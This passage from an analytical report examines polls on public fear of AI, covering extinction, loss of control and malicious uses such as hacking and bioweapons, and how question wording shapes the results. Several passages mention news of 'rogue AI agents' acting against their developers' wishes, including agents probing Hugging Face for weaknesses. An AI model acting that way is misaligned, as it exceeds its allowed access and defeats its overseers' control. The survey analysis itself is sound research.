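A poll seven months later supports the same conclusion. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That is about half of the Yahoo/YouGov result, although both polls asked what was likely. Nothing in the news would explain such a large drop in fear, and registered voters are not so different from other adults. The difference probably comes from the questions, for example from the answer options and the word "extinct", which is more definite than "destroy".

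### The polls of September 2026

Several polls followed within three weeks in September 2026, when people inside AI companies were giving unusually dramatic warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the events. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

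Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico over three days from 13 September, just after these events. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the margin of error as 2.2 points. The poll asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". The total, 63%, is the headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Other outlets rounded it up to "about two-thirds". Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, so about 15% presumably had no answer.

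This result is a majority only if it includes people who chose "moderate". Without them, 37% saw a significant or near-certain risk. The poll gave no numbers for its categories, so a moderate risk of human extinction might mean 2% to one respondent and 30% to another. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous, because some of the 17% may have been almost certain that AI *will* destroy humanity, and others only that it *could*.

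The Express Tribune reports that about half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings about AI killing humanity, while 26% thought the leaders were using the warnings to market their products. President Trump had been playing down the danger.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This worry is closer to loss of control than to extinction, and it would include an AI that injured a single person. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question was broader still, because it apparently didn't specify the risk.

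Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported a higher figure than Politico's. It found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac has traditionally interviewed random samples by telephone, whereas Public First and YouGov work online. Bogus respondents are therefore less of a concern in Quinnipiac's polls, but acquiescence is more of one.

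Quinnipiac's release opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", meaning autonomous AI systems that had acted against their developers' wishes. Two weeks earlier, the Express Tribune had reported that rogue agents from OpenAI looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

We don't know how far the warnings and incidents raised these numbers, because neither Politico nor Quinnipiac has published an earlier result for the same extinction question. Quinnipiac did repeat a question from March 2026 about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. However, the Monmouth polls show that fear for human survival can grow while opinions about daily life stay the same.

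On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked the British public whether AI causing human extinction was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Naming both answers in the question reduces the pull towards agreement. But answering "realistic" doesn't necessarily mean someone thinks extinction is likely, as most people would call a house fire a realistic prospect without expecting one.

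### Concern, likelihood, risk and threat

These results should not be read as a trend, because the questions asked for different judgements about different outcomes. In date order, they would show fear of AI falling from 61% in May 2023 to 36% by the end of 2024, rising to 53% in October 2025, halving to 27% by the following June and nearly tripling to 73% by the end of September. Most of these swings could come from differences between the questions rather than changes in opinion.

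| Poll | What people judged | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, 2023 | How worried they were | AI eventually threatens the human race's existence | 55% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Whether it was true | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | How concerned they were | AI causes the end of the human race | 43% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes | Human extinction | 16% |
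| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it was | AI destroys humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, June 2026 | How likely it was | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | How great the risk was | Advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they were | Future AI potentially threatens human survival | 73% |

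The same opinion can put a person in the majority in one poll and the minority in another. For example, a woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century might be concerned, since 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. She would then be among the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll and the 43% in YouGov's who are concerned, and she would tell Reuters/Ipsos that AI is a threat. In the Politico poll she might say "moderate" or "very small", depending on what those words mean to her. She doesn't think extinction is likely, so she would be in the minority in the Yahoo/YouGov poll and in the majority in The Argument's. Whether she puts AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction depends on how likely she thinks other causes are, such as asteroids.

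"Concern" combines how probable people think something is, how bad they think it would be and how much they tend to worry in general, so it measures feeling reasonably well but probability poorly. "Likely" refers only to probability. In ordinary speech it means more likely than not, but the Yahoo/YouGov results suggest that many people use "somewhat likely" for anything they consider possible. Respondents who call something a "threat" are saying that the danger exists, but very little about how large it is. "Risk" comes in degrees, so the result depends on how many of them the pollster adds together.

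Verb choice also matters, because people agree more readily that something *could* happen than that it *will*. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially", contains two hedges, which may be one reason its figure is the highest in the table.

True repeats of a question avoid most of these problems. Two sets of repeats on extinction have published results. Monmouth polled in 2015 and 2023, and YouGov has figures from 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 for its question about the end of the human race. YouGov's list of causes should become a third set. Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare and that most surveys cover only one point in time.

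Groups within the same poll can also be compared, because they answered the same question. If Democrats are more worried than Republicans in one poll and less worried in another, a difference in wording is a less likely explanation than it is when overall totals differ. By this measure, the partisan gap in the United States reversed between 2023 and 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, about 70% of people who voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden's voters. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's.

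Responses to YouGov's repeated question confirm the change and show that it came from liberals rather than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Unless people in the middle had become much less worried, concern among Americans as a whole must have grown. This is the best evidence that some of the high figures from September 2026 reflect a real increase, though it can't show how large the increase was.

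Landymore reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. The political gap in the Politico poll must therefore come from people who see a significant or moderate risk.

### What the questions leave out

Few of these questions specify a period. Monmouth asked about what AI could "eventually" do, Yahoo/YouGov about "some point in the future", and YouGov's repeated question has no time limit at all. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 0.2% chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. The chance over *t* years is then

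1 − (1 − 0.002)^*t*

which comes to 2% over ten years, about 14% by 2100 and 86% over a thousand years. This person should call extinction very unlikely if the question concerns the next decade and likely if it concerns all of the future. A politician deciding what to do before the next election would want to know about the first. Rethink Priorities, which asked about 10 years, 50 years and the year 2100, is the main exception, along with Zhang and Dafoe's ten-year question about global risks.

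Most of the questions also don't specify a cause, although an AI system that escapes control and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would call for different precautions. Quinnipiac came closest to separating these causes when it asked which worried people more. Autonomous AI agents harming humanity was the choice of 33%, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm it. But that question was about harm in general, so the answers don't show what the 73% expected to threaten human survival.

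The extinction questions don't measure what people would give up to reduce the danger. Respondents can say they are very concerned without having to sacrifice anything. Surveys would be more informative if they asked whether people would accept waiting longer for cures for diseases, paying higher taxes or losing a chatbot they use every day, and varied the size of the sacrifice. Politico and Quinnipiac asked separately about slowing AI down, but support for slowing the industry doesn't show how much respondents would personally give up. Their concern may not be very strong, since only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their two most important issues.

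Hardly any poll covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The closest is a Yahoo/YouGov poll in which 63% of respondents thought it likely that humans "won't be able to control it anymore". That was ten points more than expected AI to destroy humanity, so at least a tenth of the sample expected humans to lose control without expecting destruction. The survey didn't ask what they imagined would follow. Some may have pictured a world that AI runs well on people's behalf, and others one in which nobody can ever again change a law or remove a government without AI's consent. The survey also didn't ask whether people would consider such a world a catastrophe. A question could describe it in a sentence or two, state that humans could never regain control, and ask respondents to compare it with extinction.

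## Questions about malicious use

Pollsters usually ask about malicious use as one item in a list, alongside risks such as job losses, biased hiring or human extinction. The answers show that people take AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons seriously, and that more people worry about these than about extinction. They show much less about what kind of attack people have in mind, because a survey that covers a dozen risks can describe each in only a few words.

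Researchers can also leave out misuse when they summarise survey results. Dreksler and colleagues begin their overview of public attitudes with six main insights, and the only specific risk they name there is the automation of jobs.

### The 2018 list of AI challenges

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey has some of the most fully described questions on misuse. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 13 "AI governance challenges" and showed each respondent five at random, so that between 738 and 807 people judged each one. Respondents estimated how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then worldwide. They then rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage the challenge carefully.

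Four of the 13 challenges involve misuse, at least in part:

- AI cyberattacks, including data theft, attacks on power grids or hospital networks, and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money);
- digital manipulation, meaning the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content online;
- AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties;
- lethal autonomous weapons, or military robots that can attack targets without human control.

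The table uses the full results published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its middle column combines all respondents who put the chance of an effect on large numbers of Americans at 60% or more.

| Challenge | At least 60% likely | Very important to manage |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 59% | 59% |
| Digital manipulation | 58% | 58% |
| Data privacy | 56% | 64% |
| Cyberattacks | 56% | 62% |
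| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 52% | 59% |
| Unemployment caused by automation | 48% | 54% |
| AI acting against human values | 46% | 56% |
| Bias in hiring | 46% | 57% |
| US-China arms race | 44% | 56% |
| Errors in diagnosing disease | 44% | 56% |
| Bias in criminal justice | 38% | 56% |
| Autonomous weapons | 38% | 58% |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 37% | 53% |

Respondents ranked three of the four misuse items among the four most likely challenges. The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release, when few respondents could have used AI to write a convincing scam message themselves. Their estimates were mostly a little higher for the whole world than for the United States. The difference was largest for autonomous weapons, at 47% for the world and 38% for the United States, presumably because Americans expected armies to use such weapons mainly in other countries.

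The importance ratings are less informative because they are close together. With about 770 respondents per item, the margin of error is around 3.5 points for a single figure and 5 points for the difference between two. Cyberattacks and data privacy rate clearly higher than the items at the bottom of the list, but most items in between are effectively tied. Respondents didn't have to choose among the challenges, so they could call every one very important.

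Far fewer respondents thought autonomous weapons were likely to affect many Americans than thought surveillance was, but almost the same share considered each very important to manage. Respondents were evidently considering how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it was.

The descriptions may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read that "computer scientists have shown" that AI can launch effective cyberattacks, but only that "some worry" about surveillance. The first description gave people who had never thought about AI and hacking an expert's reason to take it seriously before they rated it. Even so, 12% answered "I don't know" when rating the importance of cyberattacks, and 15% did so for autonomous weapons.

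The same survey's list of 15 global risks shows how easily concern about misuse can go unnoticed. The item on harmful consequences of AI covered both intended and unintended consequences, so it combined misuse with accidents. Only 28% put its chance of happening within ten years at 60% or more, the second-lowest result of the 15. About 62% gave large-scale cyberattacks the same odds, the second-highest result, but that item did not mention AI.

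These answers are hard to reconcile with the 56% who thought AI cyberattacks were at least 60% likely to affect large numbers of Americans. An AI cyberattack is a harmful consequence of AI, so the broader category should be at least as likely. The discrepancy is partly because a global risk had to affect at least a tenth of the world's population, which is a much higher threshold. But people probably also find it easier to picture hackers shutting down a hospital than "harmful consequences" in general. If the researchers had asked only the general question, they could have concluded that Americans weren't very worried about AI being turned against them.

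### Hacking, bioweapons and extinction

More recent lists have put misuse next to human extinction. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos, which used Ipsos's probability-based panel. Respondents rated several possible consequences of the growth of AI:

| Possible consequence | High risk |
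|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Views on hacking also differed less between groups than views on extinction. Majorities in every age group and among Democrats, independents and Republicans called hacking a high risk, whereas 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said the same of extinction.

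The 73% is not necessarily a measure of concern about misuse, because the item as ABC News reports it doesn't mention a human attacker. A respondent who remembered September's news about OpenAI's rogue agents could have called AI hacking a high risk while thinking of loss of control. Others will have pictured a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

The 40-point gap between hacking and extinction may reflect how likely people think each one is, rather than how much they care about it. In ordinary speech, a "high risk" is mainly a probable one, and hacking happens every day.

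YouGov's June 2025 poll avoids part of this problem because it measured concern about both subjects. In that poll, 63% of respondents were very concerned about deepfakes and 16% were very concerned about the end of the human race. So people also feel more strongly about familiar forms of misuse, or at least more people feel strongly about them. But deepfakes are not always malicious, and some respondents may have been thinking of satire or of films that use an actor's likeness without permission.

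Second-hand accounts of surveys from 2023 suggest a similar pattern. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 75% of respondents were reportedly very or extremely concerned about AI-enabled bioweapons, and 50% about extinction. In the British government's tracker, about two-thirds of respondents reportedly worried about AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks, and slightly fewer worried about loss of control. Misuse was also reportedly among the top concerns in the 21-country survey from that autumn.

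If those figures are right, the British one is perhaps the most interesting because the gap is so small. Many people who hesitate to say that AI will end the human race may find it believable that humans could lose control of it. If so, they doubt extinction more than they doubt that AI could act on its own.

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues had about 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers rate a list of large-scale AI risks. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. But the samples are too small to show much about how individual risks compare. Even if they were random, the margin of error would be almost 5 percentage points for the voters and 9 for the researchers.

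### AI as a defence against pandemics

Attitudes to biological risks look quite different when people consider AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In 2025 the non-profit Seismic Foundation asked 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland where AI would make things better or worse. Of the areas listed, respondents expected AI to help most with biosecurity and pandemic prevention. People with high incomes were even more optimistic.

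To a specialist, biosecurity includes stopping a terrorist from making a virus, but most respondents had lived through COVID-19 and probably thought of faster vaccines, better tests and earlier warnings, which AI may well improve. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the high level of concern about AI-enabled bioweapons. The survey doesn't separate people who had considered engineered pathogens and decided that the benefits were greater from people who never thought of the danger.

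Both results can also be accurate. Suppose AI shortens the search for a vaccine in every future outbreak but also makes it slightly more likely that someone will engineer a pandemic. A person could reasonably expect the overall effect to be positive and still be very concerned about bioweapons. Neither a question about the overall effect nor one about bioweapons alone would capture both that concern and the hope for vaccines.

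Respondents also rated biosecurity and pandemic prevention as less of a problem today than everything else on the list except AI itself. A few years after COVID-19, many may have thought the problem of pandemics was largely over, and it is easier to be optimistic about AI in an area that doesn't seem to be in trouble. Whatever the reason, the survey gives grounds for doubting that the public shares specialists' fear of AI-designed pathogens, even though most people express concern when a pollster mentions bioweapons.

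### Harmful people or autonomous AI

The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose between two dangers, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm while 33% chose autonomous agents. A further 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Among those who picked one of the two, 61% chose humans. This is striking because the poll came just after several weeks of news about rogue agents, which should have led more people to choose autonomous agents.

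The question measured how many people worried more about one danger than the other, but not how much more they worried. It therefore doesn't support the comment by Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. If every respondent had been almost equally worried about both dangers, but slightly more about human misuse, the result could have been 100% to 0%.

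Many people clearly worry about both human misuse of AI and AI acting on its own. A CBS News poll published twelve days before Quinnipiac's found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Only 33% told Quinnipiac that autonomous agents were their greater concern, so many of the 52% who chose humans probably worry about autonomous AI too. The 52% figure therefore doesn't show that most of the public dismisses loss of control.

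The two options also overlap. A criminal could release an AI agent with instructions to steal as much money as possible and let it choose its own victims and methods. Both the human and the autonomous agent would then have done the harm. Respondents who considered such a case had no good way to answer. Some may have blamed humans for everything an AI system does because humans built it.

"Humans" is equally broad, covering terrorists, scammers, foreign governments, the American government, employers and the companies that develop AI. In the same poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Some respondents may therefore think that these leaders are the people most likely to use AI against humanity.

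That possibility matters for policy. A government afraid of terrorists might want a few trusted companies to keep their most capable models to themselves. But if the danger is that those companies will abuse their power, the same policy would make it worse. A politician who cited the 52% to support tighter control of models could be proposing the opposite of what some of those respondents want.

### Attackers, victims and scale

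A question about misuse can be vague about who causes the harm, who suffers it and how bad it is. The table compares the misuse items from the 2018 survey with the two items from autumn 2026.

| Item | Who causes the harm | Who or what suffers it | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, 2018 | Not specified | Governments, companies, organisations and individuals | From phishing to the shutdown of power grids |
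| Digital manipulation, 2018 | Governments, private groups and individuals | Internet users | Not specified |
| Surveillance, 2018 | Governments, companies and employers | Not specified | Violations of privacy and civil liberties |
| Autonomous weapons, 2018 | Militaries, terrorists and other groups | Not specified | "Mass violence" |
| Harm by humans, Quinnipiac 2026 | "Humans" | "Humanity" | Not specified |
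| AI hacking, ABC 2026 | AI, with no person mentioned | Secure computer systems | Not specified |

The 2018 descriptions are the most specific, but even they combine very different events. Most phishing victims lose some money and have a few stressful days, whereas an attack on hospital networks could kill patients. Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely AI cyberattacks were to affect "large numbers of people", and phishing alone would meet that condition. The 56% who thought this likely may therefore have included many who expected only more scam emails.

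Pollsters who report only that people are very concerned about criminals using AI give policymakers very little help in choosing measures, because people can have different crimes in mind. One person may have a grandmother who sent money to a caller with a cloned copy of her grandson's voice, while another may have read about AI helping people make nerve agents. Banks could help the first by delaying unusual payments, and the second might want AI developers to withhold certain chemical knowledge from the public, but neither measure would address the other person's concern.

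Most people would agree that using AI for fraud is misuse, but they disagree about police using facial recognition or an army using autonomous weapons, and their answer may depend on whose police or army it is. The 2018 survey has some evidence of this. Among 510 respondents who had read only a short, neutral text about competition with China, 49% agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this might worsen an arms race, and 14% disagreed. In the survey as a whole, 58% of those asked about autonomous weapons called the issue very important to manage. Many Americans may want their own military to have AI but want other people's weapons restricted.

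The item on autonomous weapons was also ambiguous, because its heading was about banning them but respondents rated how important it was to manage "the following challenge" carefully. Someone who considered the weapons dangerous but opposed a ban, perhaps because other countries would ignore it, had to guess which opinion the researchers wanted. So the 58% can't be read as support for a ban.

Vague wording also makes it harder to compare answers over time. To most people, "AI cyberattacks" were rather theoretical in 2018 but a familiar part of the news by 2026. If a pollster repeated the same question and found more concern, people might have become more afraid of the same attacks, or they might now be picturing worse ones. A question that specified the attacker and the damage would make it easier to tell which.

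### How likely a mass-casualty attack is

Pollsters have very rarely asked people how likely it is that someone will use AI to kill a large number of people. The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey came close. In its section on global risks, 33% of respondents thought it at least 60% likely that weapons of mass destruction would be used within ten years, and 50% thought the same of large-scale terrorist attacks. The survey also covered harmful consequences of AI, but as a separate risk, so respondents did not have to consider whether terrorists might use AI to make a weapon of mass destruction.

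Of the 13 AI challenges, only the failure of critical systems had a description that mentioned a number of deaths, and it concerned accidents. According to its description, some people worried that such failures could kill 10% or more of all humans. Among respondents, 37% thought this challenge had at least a 60% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans.

Those respondents were more likely thinking of power cuts and hospital computers breaking down, which the description also brought to mind, than of a tenth of humanity dying. If they had all been thinking of deaths on that scale, their answers would be astonishingly pessimistic and hard to reconcile with the 28% who gave the same odds to harmful consequences of AI in general. Respondents could misread a question about mass-casualty attacks in the same way unless the question itself stated the number of deaths.

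A survey question about malicious use would also need to separate AI's contribution from the risk that would exist without it. People have used chemical and biological weapons without AI, and some will probably try again. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people within the next decade, and that the chance would be 8% if AI didn't exist. The respondent would answer 10%, but would attribute only 2 points of that to AI. Another respondent might answer 4% but attribute 3 points to AI. The second respondent thinks an attack is less likely but that AI adds more to the risk.

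The public's estimates would not be much use as forecasts, since even AI developers have been unsure how much their models could help novices make bioweapons. But the estimates would show whether people are concerned because they expect an attack or only because they find bioweapons horrifying. Existing polls on concern can't distinguish between these reasons.

### Who should prevent misuse

Several surveys have asked whom people trust with AI in general, which is different from asking who should stop criminals from using it. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage each challenge, grouping the two together. A respondent who wanted the police to deal with AI fraud and one who wanted AI developers to prevent it would have given the same answer.

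The researchers also asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to manage AI in the public interest. 42% had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies, compared with 27% for the federal government and 21% for Facebook, which had recently been in the news over its handling of personal data. These figures don't measure whom people would hold responsible for a particular crime, since someone with no confidence in the government's ability to regulate technology may still expect it to catch terrorists.

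Zhang and Dafoe did ask about preventing misuse internationally, specifically how likely the United States and China were to be able to cooperate on several of the challenges. This measured what people expected rather than what they wanted. For cooperation against AI cyberattacks, 25% put the chance at 60% or more, while 37% put it below 40%. Answers were almost the same for a ban on autonomous weapons (23% and 37%), and respondents were even more pessimistic about cooperation against AI-assisted surveillance (18% and 45%).

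Recent questions about the government's role have focused on other dangers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an Associated Press-NORC poll in which people rated possible government priorities on AI. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The other priorities it lists are limiting environmental harm, growing the economy, promoting innovation and competing with China. None of these priorities is about stopping people from misusing AI, although Quinnipiac had found eight days earlier that more Americans were worried about misuse than about autonomous agents.

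Keeping AI under human control would not prevent misuse, because an AI system that follows a terrorist's instructions is under human control. Some of the respondents who supported human control may have meant control by responsible people, but the wording doesn't include that condition. The support of eight in ten respondents is therefore good evidence that people want to prevent loss of control, but much weaker evidence that they want action against fraud or AI-assisted attacks.

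A better question would have to name the actors who might be responsible. An AI-assisted bank fraud, for example, could involve the company that developed the model, the website that hosted it, the telephone network that carried the call, the bank that made the payment and the police. Some people may also hold the victim partly responsible. Views could easily differ by type of misuse, since a bank can do something about fraud but not about a pathogen.

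### What limits on access people would accept

Many of the measures governments and companies can take against misuse limit what people can do with AI. A developer can check the identity of anyone who wants to use its most capable models, decline to publish a model for others to download and modify, or have its models refuse questions about dangerous viruses. These measures also affect people who mean no harm. A biology student might not get help with an assignment, and a journalist might not want to show a passport before asking about a sensitive subject.

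Most polls on AI safety ask about measures whose drawbacks would fall on someone other than the respondent. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were opposed. This question is better than one that mentions no drawback. But slower development is an abstract drawback to most people, and some of them want it. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. For them, the supposed drawback was another reason to support the requirement. The poll also found that 91% considered it at least somewhat important to establish "guardrails", a word that could refer to almost any rule.

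None of these results shows whether people would accept a limit on their own use. Someone who supports safety standards for companies may object to an identity check, for privacy reasons or because they don't trust the company with their passport. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so this objection could be common. Others may accept an identity check but object to a model that refuses to answer them.

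Zhang and Dafoe showed in 2018 that a survey can state a drawback for each side of an issue. Besides the statement about investing in military AI, they asked whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race, even if this meant giving up some U.S. advantages. In the group that had read only the neutral text, 49% agreed and 16% disagreed, almost the same result as for investing more. Respondents rated the two statements separately and could support both, so the results don't show which they would choose if they had to.

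Questions about access to AI would have the same problem. If pollsters asked whether companies should stop terrorists from getting help with bioweapons, and separately whether adults should be free to ask AI about any subject, majorities could well say yes to both. To find out which matters more to people, a pollster would have to describe a specific restriction, say how much misuse it might prevent and whom it would inconvenience, and make respondents choose.

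## What people mention without being prompted

Open-ended questions show which risks people think of before a pollster names any. In response, only a minority of respondents have mentioned extinction, loss of control or malicious use, although most people express concern about at least some of these when a pollster names them.

Researchers have to give people a topic even when a question is open-ended. Some ask about human extinction and count how many people mention AI, while others ask about AI and count how many mention extinction or crime. The results can differ a great deal, because someone who thinks of robots when asked how humanity might end may think of homework when asked about AI.

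### AI as a cause of extinction

The longest series of surveys comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of risks to humanity's survival. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The researchers count anyone who lists AI or something similar as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. They recruit 300 adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

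The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. With 300 respondents each time, the margin of error for a change between two surveys is roughly 5 to 7 points. The rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, and the rise from 7% to 12% is barely outside the margin of error. The last two rises, of 9 and 10 points, are more convincing. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and news about rogue AI agents over the summer caused the latest rise. The timing fits, but two surveys months apart can't show which events changed people's minds.

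The share of people who name AI unprompted doesn't necessarily rise and fall with concern about it. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024 on YouGov's repeated question about the end of the human race. The Observatory's figure for unprompted mentions did not fall between April 2023 and April 2024, though the two periods only partly overlap. People may still associate AI with extinction while worrying less about it.

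The level is less trustworthy than the trend. The Observatory calls the method rough, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. A comparison with YouGov gives another reason for caution. In August 2025, 16% of Americans chose AI from YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction, and four months later 24% of the Observatory's respondents named it without a list, though one would expect a list to produce the higher figure. YouGov's respondents could choose fewer than three causes, which explains part of the difference, but people who take online studies for pay may also hear more about AI than most Americans do. The Observatory doesn't mention weighting its results to correct for this.

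Readers of the December 2025 results objected to calling people "unaware" if they didn't list AI. Someone can know the arguments about AI and still think three other causes are more likely. A top-three ranking is also a poor measure of how probable people think a cause is, since one person might give their third most likely cause a 10% chance and another might give theirs one in a million. The Existential Risk Observatory agreed with both points but doubted that they mattered much, arguing that very few people have three other serious worries about extinction.

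British results suggest that the objection about other causes matters more than that. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to lead to humanity's extinction in the next 100 years. It also used Prolific but weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in that year's election. Nearly everyone gave three answers, whether or not they had three serious worries. Someone who thought first of climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic could not also list AI.

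Only 9% named AI. YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, with a list from which people could choose up to three causes:

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
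| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

The difference for AI is larger than it looks, because people gave three answers each in the open-ended survey but chose only about two causes each from YouGov's list. That should make every percentage higher in the open-ended survey. As a share of all answers, AI made up only about 3% of those people wrote themselves, but 8% or 9% of those chosen from YouGov's list.

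Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. If the first explanation is right, many of the 17% had hardly considered the risk before. If the second is right, the 9% understates how many people already had it in mind.

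Some of the gap in the table may have causes other than the type of question. The surveys were about a year apart, and nobody assigned people at random to one type of question or the other. Nuclear war was also less common in the open-ended answers, probably because many people just wrote "war", which Rethink Priorities put in a separate category. War and weapons of mass destruction together came to 75%. Something similar could have happened to AI on a smaller scale, since answers such as "technology" also had their own category.

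As with YouGov's American list, the limit of three answers makes comparisons between groups unreliable. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, even though the party's manifesto raised no concerns about it. They were also much less likely to name climate change, and Rethink Priorities suspects this left many of them with an answer free for something else.

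These results don't measure concern about malicious use well. Rethink Priorities' category for man-made pandemics included bioterrorism, so a respondent who imagined a terrorist designing a virus with an AI system, but wrote only "bioterrorism", would have been counted there and not under AI.

### What people say about AI itself

People mention everyday matters much more often when the question starts from AI. The largest study of this kind, *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022), combined 15 German surveys from May 2020 to April 2021, with 14,988 respondents in total. The surveys asked which issues related to AI had most concerned people personally in recent times, and left space for up to three answers. Respondents came from a panel that a polling company had recruited through random phone numbers, so they were probably more typical of the population than Prolific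 users are.

Just over half of respondents (51%) said that no AI issue had concerned them, and another 2% did not know the term. Of the 6,221 people (42%) who named an issue, about a third mentioned self-driving cars or other transport, 16% medicine and 7% work. Whether people can or should control AI came up 262 times, so fewer than 2% of all respondents raised it. Surveillance came up 185 times and manipulation 93 times. The researchers' full list of topics has no category for extinction.

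Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the surveys ended well over a year before ChatGPT came out. Kieslich and colleagues also wanted to know what was on people's minds, not just their fears, so many of those who mentioned self-driving cars may have been looking forward to them. But the study does show that the issues people have in mind can matter for their behaviour. Among people who named at least one issue, those who raised an ethical one (including control and surveillance) were more inclined to avoid AI, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale after allowing for age, education and interest in AI. They were also slightly more willing to discuss AI in public.

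American surveys from 2025 asked more directly about danger. In June, Pew Research Center asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to explain why. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) gives the most common reasons:

- 27% said that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy;
- 18% mentioned the effect on accurate information;
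- 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI;
- 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

These are percentages of the 57% who rated the risks as high, so about 6% of all adults mentioned malicious use and about 10% mentioned control. Others might have mentioned them too if Pew had asked everyone. The answers about control also cover more than loss of control as researchers use the term. Pew's example is from a man who expected society to be too slow in regulating AI, which could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

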